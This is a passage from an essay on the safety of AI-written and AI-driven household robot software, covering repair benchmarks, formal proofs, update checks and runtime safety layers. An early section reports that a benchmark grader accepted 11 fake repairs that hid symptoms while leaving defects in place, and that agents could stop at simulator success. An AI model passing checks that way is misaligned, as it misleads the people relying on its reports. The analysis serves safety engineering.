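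The robot could drive correctly with a hidden fault still in place. With one pair of faults, the robot steered back to its route too weakly and no longer slowed down in turns. Opus corrected only the steering, but the robot completed every mission because, with good steering, the missing slowdown made no difference on those routes. Of 49 successful repairs in tasks with two faults, only 17 removed both. More than half of the remaining faults were settings whose correct values the documentation didn't give. Where the documentation described the correct form of every hidden fault, Opus removed both faults in 14 of 19 successful repairs. This is good evidence for writing requirements down, even if an AI will read them.

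Results on real defects are much worse. Tuzikov gave three leading models the source files and a description of each failure, and each model returned one patch per defect. The models repaired between 24% and 36% of the defects. The success rate was 67% where the grader only checked whether the program kept running, and 22% where it checked how the robot behaved. Dan's agents could try their repairs in the simulator first, which may explain part of the gap with *RoboDX*. Real defects may also be subtler than planted ones.

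Tuzikov then wrote 11 fake repairs that hid the symptom but left the defect in place, and the benchmark's grader accepted all 11. A company that lets an AI agent work until the simulator reports success could accept such a repair without noticing that the defect remained.

The experiments therefore measured some of the eight faults in code that models wrote or helped to write: missing boundaries, crashes, programs that take too long and poor performance under noise. Dan planted the timestamp faults in *RoboDX*, so it can measure how well models repair stale-data faults but not how often they cause them. None of these experiments measured injuries. The crashes that Chen and colleagues warn about and the hand striking the child in the example above are both predictions from a hazard analysis.

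### Code written while the robot runs

Li and colleagues explain how a model can write a program for a single request, using the example of a household robot asked to put a moka pot on the stove. The program finds the pot in the camera image, estimates its position, chooses a grip on the handle, lifts the pot, moves it over the burner, lowers it and lets go. It relies on existing functions for seeing, planning and moving.

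*SimEX* (2026) notes that the popular version of this method writes the program in one pass, without testing it on the robot, and often depends on functions that people have carefully designed. Good functions can keep the model from controlling the motors directly, but a fault in one affects every program that uses it. *HexaShell* (2026) traces some of its robots' failures to grasps and motions inside such functions, which no program calling them could correct.

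It is safer to let the model choose only from a set of finished skills. Engineers can test each skill beforehand, but they can't test every sequence, since 20 skills give 3.2 million possible five-step errands. "Pick up the pan" and "hand it to the person" may each be harmless, but together they could put a hot pan in a child's hands. A model that writes its own program can also choose speeds, heights and forces, so the number of possibilities has no practical limit.

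Time pressure makes controlling a robot harder. GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks in the Embodied First Exam when the simulated world paused while it was thinking, and 17 when the world kept moving. Even with the pause, in one task the three strongest agents each put a battery in a bin and then tipped the robot over on the way to the next one.

Agents also do better when they can undo mistakes. Unlimited restarts raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 28% to 53% in a separate run of the 391 tasks. A robot in a kitchen can't undo a physical accident, such as spilling tea on a pet, by restarting.

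A robot that tries again after a failure has to recognise failure correctly. In one test that Li and colleagues cite, the best of 13 AI detectors scored 0.77, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. If the detector wrongly reports that a child has not taken the cup, the robot may push the cup towards the child again. Li and colleagues also cite a warning from developers of one such system that persistent retrying can be dangerous near people.

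Some systems save a program that worked and reuse it later. A program that spills a drink one time in 20 has a 95% chance of passing a single trial and being saved.

### People make these mistakes too

Anthropic attributes the near-accident in Project Fetch to a human arithmetic error. The team using Claude told its robot dog to move forward at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the dog and switched it off before it hit anyone. However, Claude had written most of the control program, and an obstacle check might have stopped the dog whatever the team typed.

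Software written before AI assistants had plenty of faults. Tuzikov cites ROBUST, a collection of 221 bugs in robot software from 2010 to 2018. Only 15 of its 156 runtime bugs came with a test that exercised them. AI-written code therefore doesn't have to be very good to match old code written by people, though years of use may have given people time to find an old program's worst faults.

AI can also help find these errors. During the Bun rewrite, a copy of Claude received only the changed code and instructions to assume it was wrong. It caught memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi (2026) had a model revise its robot code after each round of test results. The controllers were much more reliable than those written in one attempt, especially when the original request was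 vague. The benefit depends on the tests, and someone would have to think of testing a moving base.

A fair comparison would give the same written specification and deadline to real robotics engineers working without AI, others working with it, and AI agents working alone. Each group would use its normal review process. Independent testers would then run each program on the same robot without knowing who wrote it, using child dummies, frozen cameras, delayed messages and a moving base. They would count dangerous failures separately from unfinished chores.

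The number of programs would have to be large. If 10% of the engineers' programs and 5% of the AI's contained a dangerous fault, a trial would need about 430 programs in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. The count should also be per finished program, because AI can produce far more code for the same job. In Project Fetch, the team with Claude wrote 10,309 lines and the team without it 1,136, so equal faults per line would have meant nine times as many faults. (Opus 4.7 later needed only 1,045 lines.)

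None of the experiments above makes that comparison. Project Fetch compared speed and completed tasks, with one team in each condition. The Bologna study comes closest because it measured how the programs behaved in unfamiliar conditions, but it involved 13 students, a 2025 model and no real robot. It therefore remains unproven whether AI-written control code is more dangerous or safer than human code.

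## Can safety checks keep pace with changing code?

Only some safety checks can keep pace with changing code. A computer can rerun software tests within minutes of a change, but people still have to think through new hazards, and a physical trial, such as one with a real pan, takes as long as before. A careful maker will therefore have to release control software much more slowly than an AI model can write it.

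Suppose an AI agent takes ten minutes to write a new routine for gripping pans. Engineers test it on five pans, with wet and dry handles and at three fill levels, repeating each combination ten times. At three minutes a trial, the 300 trials take 15 hours of robot time, 90 times as long as writing the routine. Ten robots could finish in an hour and a half, but someone would still have to refill the pans, and someone would first have to think of testing wet handles.

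### A new way to grip a pan

Engineers use change-impact analysis to identify which safety evidence a change has made unreliable. They describe exactly what differs between the old and new versions, then follow the traceability links from the changed code to its requirements, hazards and tests. They also look for effects that no link records, such as a heavier load on a shared computer. Then they decide which checks to repeat and who must approve the result.

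In this example, the old routine squeezed a pan's handle with 35 newtons from each of two fingers. The new one uses 70 newtons from each and holds the pan 20 centimetres further from the robot's body. The stronger grip can hold the pan even when the handle is wet. Holding a pan of mass m by friction alone takes a force of mg/(2μ) from each finger, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. For a two-kilogram pan and a coefficient of 0.3, that is 33 newtons. If water halves the coefficient, the force needed rises to 65 newtons.

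| What the update changes | Hazard it reopens | Evidence to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Grip force doubles | A child's finger trapped against the handle | Force measurements, drop tests |
| Pan is 20 cm further out | Robot tips when braking, or the pan passes over a child | Stability calculation, braking and clearance tests |
| Pan hangs at a new angle | Hot liquid spills during a stop | Stopping tests with liquid |
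| Routine needs more computing power | Person detector reacts late | Timing tests under full load |

The stronger grip makes the robot less likely to drop a pan, but a trapped finger would hurt more. Seventy newtons is half the ISO/TS 15066 limit for sustained force on a hand, but that limit comes from tests on adults. The longer reach matters less. If the arm's weight is ignored, it moves the combined centre of mass of a 30-kilogram wheeled robot and the pan forward by 2 × 0.2/32 metres, or 1.25 centimetres. For the wheeled base described earlier, that lowers the braking limit by about 5%. A maker could probably accept this reduction, but would need the calculation first.

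The effect on the person detector is the easiest to overlook, because no requirement links gripping to detecting people. If the detector slows from 30 images a second to 20, the gap between images grows by 17 milliseconds, in which a walking person moves almost three centimetres.

Hazards involving speech recognition and battery charging don't need to be reopened if the maker has shown that the new routine can't interfere with those functions. The engineers responsible for each reopened hazard have to sign off again. A laboratory's certificate usually covers a particular version, so the laboratory has to decide whether the certificate still applies. In the EU, a maker would also have to tell the notified body about relevant changes to a learned safety function that the body had examined. The new grip wouldn't trigger this duty by itself, but a learned check for trapped fingers might need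 its own examination.

### Retraining without changing a line

Suppose the maker retrains the robot's VLA on 500 hours of recordings of people folding laundry. The program that runs the network stays the same, but the file of learned weights may contain billions of new numbers. No engineer can tell by reading them whether the robot now carries tea differently.

Traceability is of little use here, because every learned behaviour traces back to the same file. The analysis therefore re-examines every hazard that the model's movements could cause, including those involving knives and lamp cords. Training on a new task can also make a network worse at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The decline could be subtle. For example, a robot that has practised with towels, which it can drop harmlessly, might start letting go of mugs a fraction of a second too early.

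Engineers can feed recorded camera images to the old and new models and examine the moments where their commands differ most. This is quick because no robot has to move. But the recordings show only what the cameras saw while the old model was in control. If the new model reaches around the other side of a kettle, its next images will be unlike any in the recordings. A simulator can follow the new path, but its results are reliable only to the extent that it simulates steam, cloth and children realistically.

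A maker can reduce the work of repeating safety checks by keeping some protections outside the network. For example, the evidence for a speed limit in the motor drives still holds after the network is retrained. Using a separate model for each chore also helps. Figure's trial used one version of Helix 2.5 per chore, so retraining the towel version cannot change how another version makes a bed.

### Which tools need checking?

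Engineers use software tools to write and test code, and faults in those tools can make a robot unsafe. A faulty compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can put a mistake into a robot whose source code is correct, and a faulty test tool can hide an existing mistake. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues explain in *ISO 26262* that the car standard requires a confidence level for each tool because of these two dangers. Tool qualification is the evidence that a tool is trustworthy enough for its job. The rules cover code generators as well as compilers and test tools, according to itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*.

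According to a summary by the chip maker Analog Devices, Part 8 of ISO 26262 first gives a tool two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if the tool cannot introduce or hide a safety-related fault, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection runs from TD1, where the rest of the process is very likely to prevent or catch the tool's mistakes, to TD3, where there is little reason to expect that. A tool rated TI1 or TD1 gets tool confidence level 1 and needs no qualification. The other combinations lead to level 2 or 3, with the higher level requiring more evidence. For level 3 tools at ASIL D, the standard highly recommends testing the tool against its own requirements or developing it to a safety standard.

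A vendor cannot fully qualify a software tool in advance. Bagnara argues in *The Qualification of Software Tools* that a tool can be qualified only for the way a particular company uses it, and calls boasts about "certified tools" a marketing hoax. The company remains responsible even if the vendor supplies extensive test results.

Under DO-330, aviation's standard for qualifying software tools, a tool that checks code takes much less work to qualify than one that writes it. A tool needs qualification only if developers use it to skip, reduce or automate a required step without checking its output. For level A software, a tool that writes code needs TQL-1, the strictest of five tool qualification levels, while a tool that can only miss an error normally needs TQL-5, the least strict. A checking tool needs TQL-4 if its results also justify dropping other kinds of verification, for example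 if a proof replaces tests.

A code-writing AI model clearly belongs in TI2, and it would be very hard to qualify. Engineers can test a C compiler against the definition of the C language, but no document defines the correct response to "write a better gripping routine". *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* identifies the models' randomness as a further risk. A maker could keep one version of a model and switch off random sampling. The model would then tend to give the same answer to the same request, but that answer could be wrong, and slightly rewording the request could still produce different code. If the vendor withdrew that version, the maker would have to qualify its replacement from the start.

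The more practical course is to leave the model unqualified and check everything it writes. If the later checks are very likely to catch its mistakes, ISO 26262 allows a rating of TD1, and no qualification is necessary. The paper on co-generation describes a similar approach, combining automatic checks with a catalogue of typical faults to help human reviewers. But the maker has to justify the TD1 rating, because even a qualified MISRA checker that reliably finds forbidden constructions can pass a gripping routine that drops pans.

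### How a computer checks a proof

A machine-checked proof can catch much more than a rule checker, provided someone has stated precisely what the program should do. Take a speed limiter that replaces any commanded speed v with

u = min(max(v, −L), L),

where L is the highest permitted speed in either direction.

1. An engineer or an AI model describes the program in a formal language, such as Lean or Rocq, in which every symbol has an exact meaning.
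2. Someone states the property to prove: −L ≤ u ≤ L for every v.
3. A person or an AI model writes the proof. The smaller of two numbers cannot exceed either of them, so u is at most L. Both max(v, −L) and L are at least −L, so u is at least −L too.
4. A separate program, the proof checker, tests whether each step follows from the definitions and the steps before it.

The checker would reject this proof because L is at least −L only if L isn't negative, and the proof omits that assumption. A tired human reviewer could easily miss the omission. With L = −1, the formula always gives −1, but the property requires at least 1. The author has to add the assumption L ≥ 0, and an engineer then has to make sure that no settings file can contain a negative limit.

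Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because invented steps do no harm. A proof checker rejects them, and the model tries again. The checker is small enough for people to examine thoroughly, so they don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

### From one kernel to 123 libraries

The standard example of a proof made by experts is the one for seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the central program that shares out a computer's memory and processor time. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the kernel's size as about 8,700 lines of C. The proof shows that, for every input, the code does exactly what its specification requires. It took 20 person-years, or one working day per person for about every two lines. A robot maker that changes its software every week could not verify it at that rate.

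In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a far faster verification method, developed with the verification company Theorem. Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. It turned existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash, into mathematical statements. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and run to about 180 million lines. That is too much for anyone to read, but the proof assistant Rocq checked it. Where Claude found a bug, it could repair the code and prove the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, which few testers would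 have tried.

The comparison with seL4 makes the newer work look somewhat better than it is. The seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, while the library proofs show only that test programs won't crash in certain ways on inputs up to a set size. They also cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, on a modelled RISC-V computer, whereas a robot's computer usually runs many tasks at once. Still, proving that a balancing program cannot crash on a malformed sensor message would remove one cause of falls, and repeating the proof after each update now looks practical.

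Google DeepMind engineers and AI agents proved that the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal matches its specification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to connect the machine instructions to that specification, and passed about 1% of the code to people for review. Most of the effort went into specifications. The researchers concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove."

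A proof also covers only the software it describes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified compression program revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the unverified software the program ran on. A robot's verified speed limiter likewise depends on an operating system, a processor and motor drives that may be unverified.

### A correct proof and an unseen toddler

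Suppose the maker proves this rule for the robot's control software:

if d_measured ≤ 1 m, then speed ≤ 0.25 m/s.

Here d_measured is the camera system's reported distance to the nearest person. The family needs the same rule to hold for d_actual, the real distance. To show that it does, the maker would have to show that the camera system reports a person within a metre whenever one is really that close. This depends on conditions in the home, such as lighting, blankets and the presence of children, so it can't be established by analysing the speed limiter.

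If a toddler comes within a metre of the robot 50 times a day and the camera misses one approach in 1,000, the robot can pass the child at full speed about once every 20 days, even though the proof is still correct.

The maker could make the safety argument independent of the camera by proving that the commanded speed never exceeds 0.25 metres per second in any situation. This would be easier to prove and would protect people much better, but the robot would take at least 40 seconds to cross a ten-metre flat. Tests would still have to show that the motors and brakes keep the real speed close to the commanded speed.

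Letting an AI model write the specification as well as the proof creates a less obvious danger. Suppose a speed limit should apply at distances of one metre or less. The program measures distance in millimetres, but the model writes the condition as "distance ≤ 1". If the formal description also states, correctly, that the sensor never reports less than 50, the condition can never be true, so the theorem holds even for a program with no speed limit.

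Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, describe real cases in which AI-written formal descriptions did not match what they were meant to describe. An AI tool had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the answer is 45). It declared x to be a whole number, and because no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false claim became provable. In a benchmark of formal descriptions of existing software, leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code. One description kept old votes that the real program would have overwritten. A description of a robot's software might similarly keep a child's old position after the real software had updated it.

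People therefore have to review the specification and the description of the program, even if they never read the proof. For a speed limiter, both may fit on a single page.

### Generating code from a checked model

Engineers can also avoid having to read AI-written code by producing the code without AI. RoboSim, a notation from researchers at the University of York and their partners, lets engineers describe a robot's controller as a diagram of states, such as "approach", "grip" and "carry", with exact rules for moving between them. Each diagram has a mathematical meaning, so software can check, for example, whether the robot could start carrying before its grip is firm. A generator then turns the diagram into code.

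An AI model could still propose changes to the diagram, which an engineer can review far more quickly than thousands of lines of C++. Regenerating the code after each change also keeps the program consistent with the design. This approach catches impossible sequences, forgotten states and translation errors, but it cannot correct a wrong diagram. If the engineers define "firm" as 35 newtons, the robot will grip a wet pan with 35 newtons even if that is too weak to hold it. A VLA's movements also don't fit into such a diagram. An error in the generator can affect every controller it produces, so engineers must qualify the generator or thoroughly check its output.

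### Freezing the safety-rated part

A maker can leave the stop function unchanged for a year while updating the chore software every week. If the hardware and operating system isolate the two, a faulty update to the laundry software can't alter the stop function's code, and most of the safety evidence for that code remains valid.

Unchanged code can become unsafe when the system around it changes. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost about 40 seconds into its flight in 1996 after its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, failed to store a speed-related value that was too large for the space provided. Ariane 4 was slower and had never produced such a value. In a kitchen, a frozen stop function might be designed for an arm that never carries more than one kilogram. If the arm has an effective mass of four kilograms and a new gripping routine lets it lift three, the maximum moving mass rises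 from five kilograms to seven. At the same speed and braking force, a stop that took 10 centimetres now takes 14.

A frozen component therefore needs a written list of its assumptions about load, speed and timing, and the software should reject any update that violates one of them. The maker must also be able to unfreeze the component to fix a security flaw.

### Tests from someone who has not seen the code

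Independently written tests can catch a programmer's misreading of a requirement, provided the tester works only from the requirement. The tester should also keep some tests hidden so that an AI agent can't adjust its program just to pass them.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much written requirements help in finding bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes 21 known bugs in which software broke a rule it was supposed to follow. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them by reviewing the source code alone, and 20 when the researchers also supplied the rules. LLM-assisted fuzzing found none without the rules and one with them, so producing more test inputs did not make up for the missing rules.

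The blind result may overstate the models' ability to find bugs, because some newer models could recall most of the older bugs from their training. Mythos 5.2, a later model, found five of nine bugs that no model could recall. A new fault in a robot's private code would be more like those nine.

An independent tester doesn't help when the requirement itself is incomplete, such as a limit on the hand's speed that doesn't say the speed is measured relative to the floor. Using a second AI model as the tester takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, though it may misread requirements in the same way as the first.

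### Releasing an update to a few homes first

In a staged release, the maker sends an update to a small group of robots, watches for trouble and only then extends it to the rest. Suppose 100 robots each lift 20 pans a day, and the new routine drops one pan in 2,000. The group will drop about one pan a day, and the maker has a 95% chance of seeing at least one drop within three days. If the update had gone to 10,000 robots at once, they would have dropped about 100 pans a day.

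Rarer faults easily go unnoticed in the small group that gets an update first. A routine that drops one pan in a million would cause one drop in that group every 500 days on average, but one every five days across the fleet after the full release. Makers also need reports from families, not just logs, because a robot may wrongly record a dropped pan as a finished chore and make a faulty update look successful.

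The first families are taking part in a test and should know that they are. Starting with cold liquids in homes without toddlers limits the harm, but gives hardly any information about how safe the robot is around toddlers. The maker still needs to run laboratory tests with child dummies before extending the release to homes with children. It then needs to start with a second small group of those homes.

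### Going back to the old version

Rollback replaces a bad update with the previous version. It limits how long a known fault can hurt people, and it is often faster than writing and checking a repair. It does nothing about faults that nobody has noticed. It also does nothing about offline robots, unless they stop working when they cannot confirm that their software is still approved.

The old version may also have a security hole that attackers have since learned to use. Reverting a single component can create an untested combination, such as the old gripping routine with the new person detector. Five components with two versions each make 32 combinations. It is safer to restore a complete set that passed its tests together, including the learned weights, the settings and the code that prepares the camera images.

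A robot carrying a pan of boiling water to the sink has to put the pan down before it restarts, whereas a phone can restart in the middle of almost anything.

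## Can a small safety layer contain a complex controller?

A safety layer is a separate, simpler component that checks the main controller's commands and can change or block them. It can hold even a complex controller to limits on speed, distance and force, because checking those limits doesn't require understanding the chore. It protects people much less reliably when the danger depends on what an object is, what it contains or what happened to it earlier.

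### A simple controller in reserve

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", according to Crenshaw (2008). An unverified controller normally runs the machine. A verified monitor checks the machine's state and switches control to a verified fallback while the fallback can still keep the machine safe. In a household robot, the unverified controller might be a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters, and the fallback might be a short program that brakes the wheels.

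*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the broader term "runtime assurance" for any mechanism that corrects unsafe commands while a machine is operating. In its opening example, from May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 fighter during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, without having to determine why it was diving, then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

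The hard part is deciding when the safety layer should take over. A car heading towards a wall at 100 miles per hour, two feet away, has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish states that break no rule now from states in which the machine can keep obeying the rules. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the fallback controller can keep the machine safe from then on. A common switching rule is to shrink the recoverable region by the distance the machine could travel in one time step, and switch to the fallback at the edge of the smaller region.

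This arrangement is attractive for robots whose software changes often. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the layer gets no harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when that controller changes. The layer's assumptions must still hold, however. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for learned controllers because fully verifying a realistic one is still infeasible.

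The safety layer takes away some of the robot's freedom of movement. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) notes that a Simplex system can let the main controller operate only within the region from which the fallback provably recovers. The paper's mobile robot recalculates that region for its current situation and picks the best of several fallbacks. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback.

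### The barrier condition

A layer can also correct a command slightly instead of taking over completely. Many such filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), which measures how much safety margin the robot has left in state x. The margin is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter allows a command u only if

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, where f describes how the robot's state changes without a command, g describes the effect of the command, and ∇h converts that motion into a change in margin. On the right, the function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows as the margin grows. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero.

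Suppose h is the distance to a forbidden area and α(h) is 0.25h per second. A robot two metres from the area may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second, and at 0.4 metres it may approach at up to 0.1 metres per second. If it starts two metres away and always moves as fast as the rule allows, its distance after t seconds is 2e^(−0.25t) metres, which never reaches zero.

Several commands usually satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the main controller's command. When the robot is far from any hazard, the main controller's command satisfies the condition, so the filter passes it through unchanged.

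### A braking filter for a hallway

The example above assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A real robot has to brake, so its margin has to include the stopping distance:

h = d − m − vτ − v²/2a,

where d is the distance to the person, m the gap to leave, v the robot's speed, τ the delay before braking begins and a the deceleration. The filter keeps h at zero or above. Solving for v gives the highest speed allowed:

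v = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2a(d − m)).

If a robot is 1.0 metre from a person who is standing still, must stop 0.2 metres away, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared after a 0.2-second delay, its speed limit is −0.4 + √(0.16 + 3.2), or about 1.43 metres per second. At that speed, it travels 0.29 metres before the brakes act and 0.51 metres while braking, which uses up the available 0.8 metres.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

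| What changes | Highest speed at 1.0 m |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.43 m/s |
| A slippery floor halves the braking to 1 m/s² | 1.08 m/s |
| The delay is 0.5 seconds | 1.05 m/s |
| A full cup limits braking to 0.57 m/s² | 0.85 m/s |
| The person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s | 0.43 m/s |

The full-cup figure is the average deceleration of the fixed arm that stopped from about half a metre per second in 0.87 seconds without spilling. A later version of that work, *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026), describes the gentle stop as a safety layer that engineers can add to existing motion planners.

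A safety filter that contains a wrong number can pass every test of its logic and still let the robot hurt someone. For example, if the robot approaches a person at 1.43 metres per second on a floor that allows only half the expected braking, it hits them at about 0.8 metres per second. A walking person is even harder to protect, because the calculation in the last row only ensures that the robot stops before the gap closes, and the person can still walk into the stopped robot.

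### A verified layer on a real robot

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) tests a small verified layer under a large learned model. One of the test robots is a Stretch, a light wheeled machine with an arm, which has to drive to a place named in an instruction. The large model reduces images and words to a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A second network, with two layers of only 32 units, combines this list with laser distance readings and decides whether the robot turns left, turns right or drives forward.

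Because the second network is so small, a verification program can examine it. The program looks for sets of distance readings for which the network never chooses a dangerous move, whatever numbers the large model supplies. In a simulated version with a VLA, it certified 91.2% of the possible inputs in about 45 minutes. While the robot drives, a shield checks the network's choices for the remaining inputs and replaces unsafe ones. (The certificate is statistical, and tolerates unsafe choices in up to 0.5% of the certified region.)

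On the real robot, the shielded system had no collisions in 18 runs and reached its goal in 61.1% of them. Without the shield, it reached the goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. This is a large improvement, but with only 18 runs, the shielded system's true collision rate could still be as high as about 15% at 95% confidence. In simulation, the shield also eliminated all violations in the VLA version, but the success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%.

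The layer's sensing is its weakest point for use in a home. In simulation, it used 11 laser rays spread over the half-circle in front of the robot. If the rays are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are about 31 centimetres apart one metre away, so the sensor could miss a cat sitting between them. Corsi and colleagues also exclude hazards that a distance sensor can't measure, such as a glass too near the edge of a table.

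### A cup of water and a dry sponge

A robot arm carrying water over a laptop can ruin the laptop without touching it. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter that treats a cup of water differently from a dry sponge. The filter first builds a labelled three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 camera images. It then queries a language model, GPT-4o, about each pair of objects. For a cup of water and a laptop, the resulting constraints are that the cup must not go above the laptop, the arm should approach cautiously, and the hand must keep the cup upright.

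The first two rules become barrier conditions. The space above the laptop becomes a forbidden region, and "cautiously" means a smaller α, which limits how fast the margin can shrink. In one demonstration, the cautious setting let the margin shrink at a quarter of the normal rate. Keeping the cup upright is a softer rule, which the filter weighs against following the operator's command.

A person steered the arm through three scenes with various objects in its hand. The table gives the average share of the time in which the arm broke at least one constraint, for some of the combinations:

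| Scene and held object | No filter | Collision filter | Filter with rules about meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books, cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |

In a kitchen, the same filter kept learned controllers from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove.

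Brunke and colleagues counted violations only of the constraints the system had generated, so the zeros show that the filter obeys its rules, but not that the rules are complete. They tested the rules separately against more than 50 constraints they had worked out in advance. GPT-4o found 99% of them, but 40% of the constraints it produced were unnecessary. Unnecessary constraints are safer than missing ones, though a family might lose patience with a robot that refuses harmless tasks, such as carrying water past a bread bin. The researchers had also adjusted their questions until the answers were accurate enough on their validation data, so the system may perform worse in an unfamiliar kitchen.

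Nothing in the scenes moved unless the robot moved it, so they didn't represent a home with a toddler moving around. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) turns similar rules into a three-dimensional risk map that also accounts for the scene's layout. Its case study used simulated homes.

### Thirty trials with a four-legged robot

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system from the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University that works out its safety rules as it moves through a building it has no map of. A vision-language model examines the camera image and might label the area around a wet-floor sign unsafe. A second model finds the sign's pixels, and depth measurements place them on a floor map with 20-centimetre squares. A barrier condition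 then keeps the robot out of the squares marked unsafe.

The researchers ran the CORE safety filter on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. In half of the 30 trials, the main controller was steering the robot somewhere it should not go. In the other half, the route was safe and CORE had no reason to intervene. CORE responded correctly in 26 trials, 13 of each kind. A filter that only avoided obstacles allowed every safe route but stopped none of the unsafe ones.

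In one of CORE's four failures, the vision-language model misread the scene and imposed too strict a rule, which blocked a safe route. The other three came from misplaced boundaries and objects that the system failed to recognise. None came from poor enforcement of a correct boundary, so a mathematical proof about the barrier condition would not have prevented them.

Speed is also a problem in a home. The vision-language model took 4.1 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers more than six metres. CORE's safety argument also assumes that the robot detects an unsafe area before entering it. This assumption is reasonable for a wet-floor sign, which does not move, but not for a child who runs in from the next room.

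Ravichandran and colleagues calculate a guarantee that 90% of trips will be safe if their estimate of the model's error rate is right. A robot that makes 20 trips a day could enter a forbidden area on two of them and still meet the guarantee.

### Can a small brain check a big one?

Guillaume Binet of Copper Robotics thinks engineers expect too much of small safety layers. In *The “Small Brain vs. Big Brain” Problem in Autonomous Robotics* (June 2026), he argued that a checker simple enough to specify fully cannot judge a controller that understands more. If the checker could tell whether the controller's decisions were right, it might as well drive the robot itself. If it overrules the controller by simple rules, the whole robot performs only as well as those rules.

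Binet allows one exception. A safety layer can use physics alone to determine whether a collision is unavoidable within the next second or so. But a layer that relies on this acts late and without reasoning about the scene. In Binet's example, a vehicle brakes to soften its impact with a pebble, and an 18-wheeler that cannot stop rams it from behind.

A small safety layer can sometimes contain a complex controller, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A program can confirm that a list of numbers is in order by comparing each number with the next, however complex the program that sorted it. Similarly, the braking filter needs a distance, a speed and a few constants, and it works the same way whether the robot is bringing tea or folding towels. The F-16's pilot knew far more about flying than was built into the system that pulled the aircraft out of its dive. The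 most direct example is the certificate from Corsi and colleagues, which holds for any output of the large model, including a nonsensical one.

Binet's exception also covers more cases in a home than on a road, because a household robot can move slowly and has no lorry behind it that could hit it when it stops. A hard stop can still spill the tea a robot is carrying or make a humanoid fall.

For hazards that depend on meaning, though, Binet is largely right. To choose the gentler deceleration, the braking filter needs to detect that a cup is full, which it can't do from distance and speed. A force sensor in the wrist could detect the extra 250 grams of a quarter-litre of tea, but a mug of pencils might weigh the same. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder case, in which a robot told to clean the kitchen should not mix bleach and ammonia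 because together they give off toxic gas. No limit on speed or force would prevent the robot from mixing them.

To catch such a mistake, the checker needs to recognise the bottles and have some knowledge of chemistry. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) explores a learned filter that accepts restrictions in ordinary language, including some that were not in its training data. Such a filter could cover far more household hazards than a braking rule, but it is also a large learned model and has much the same verification problems as the controller it checks.

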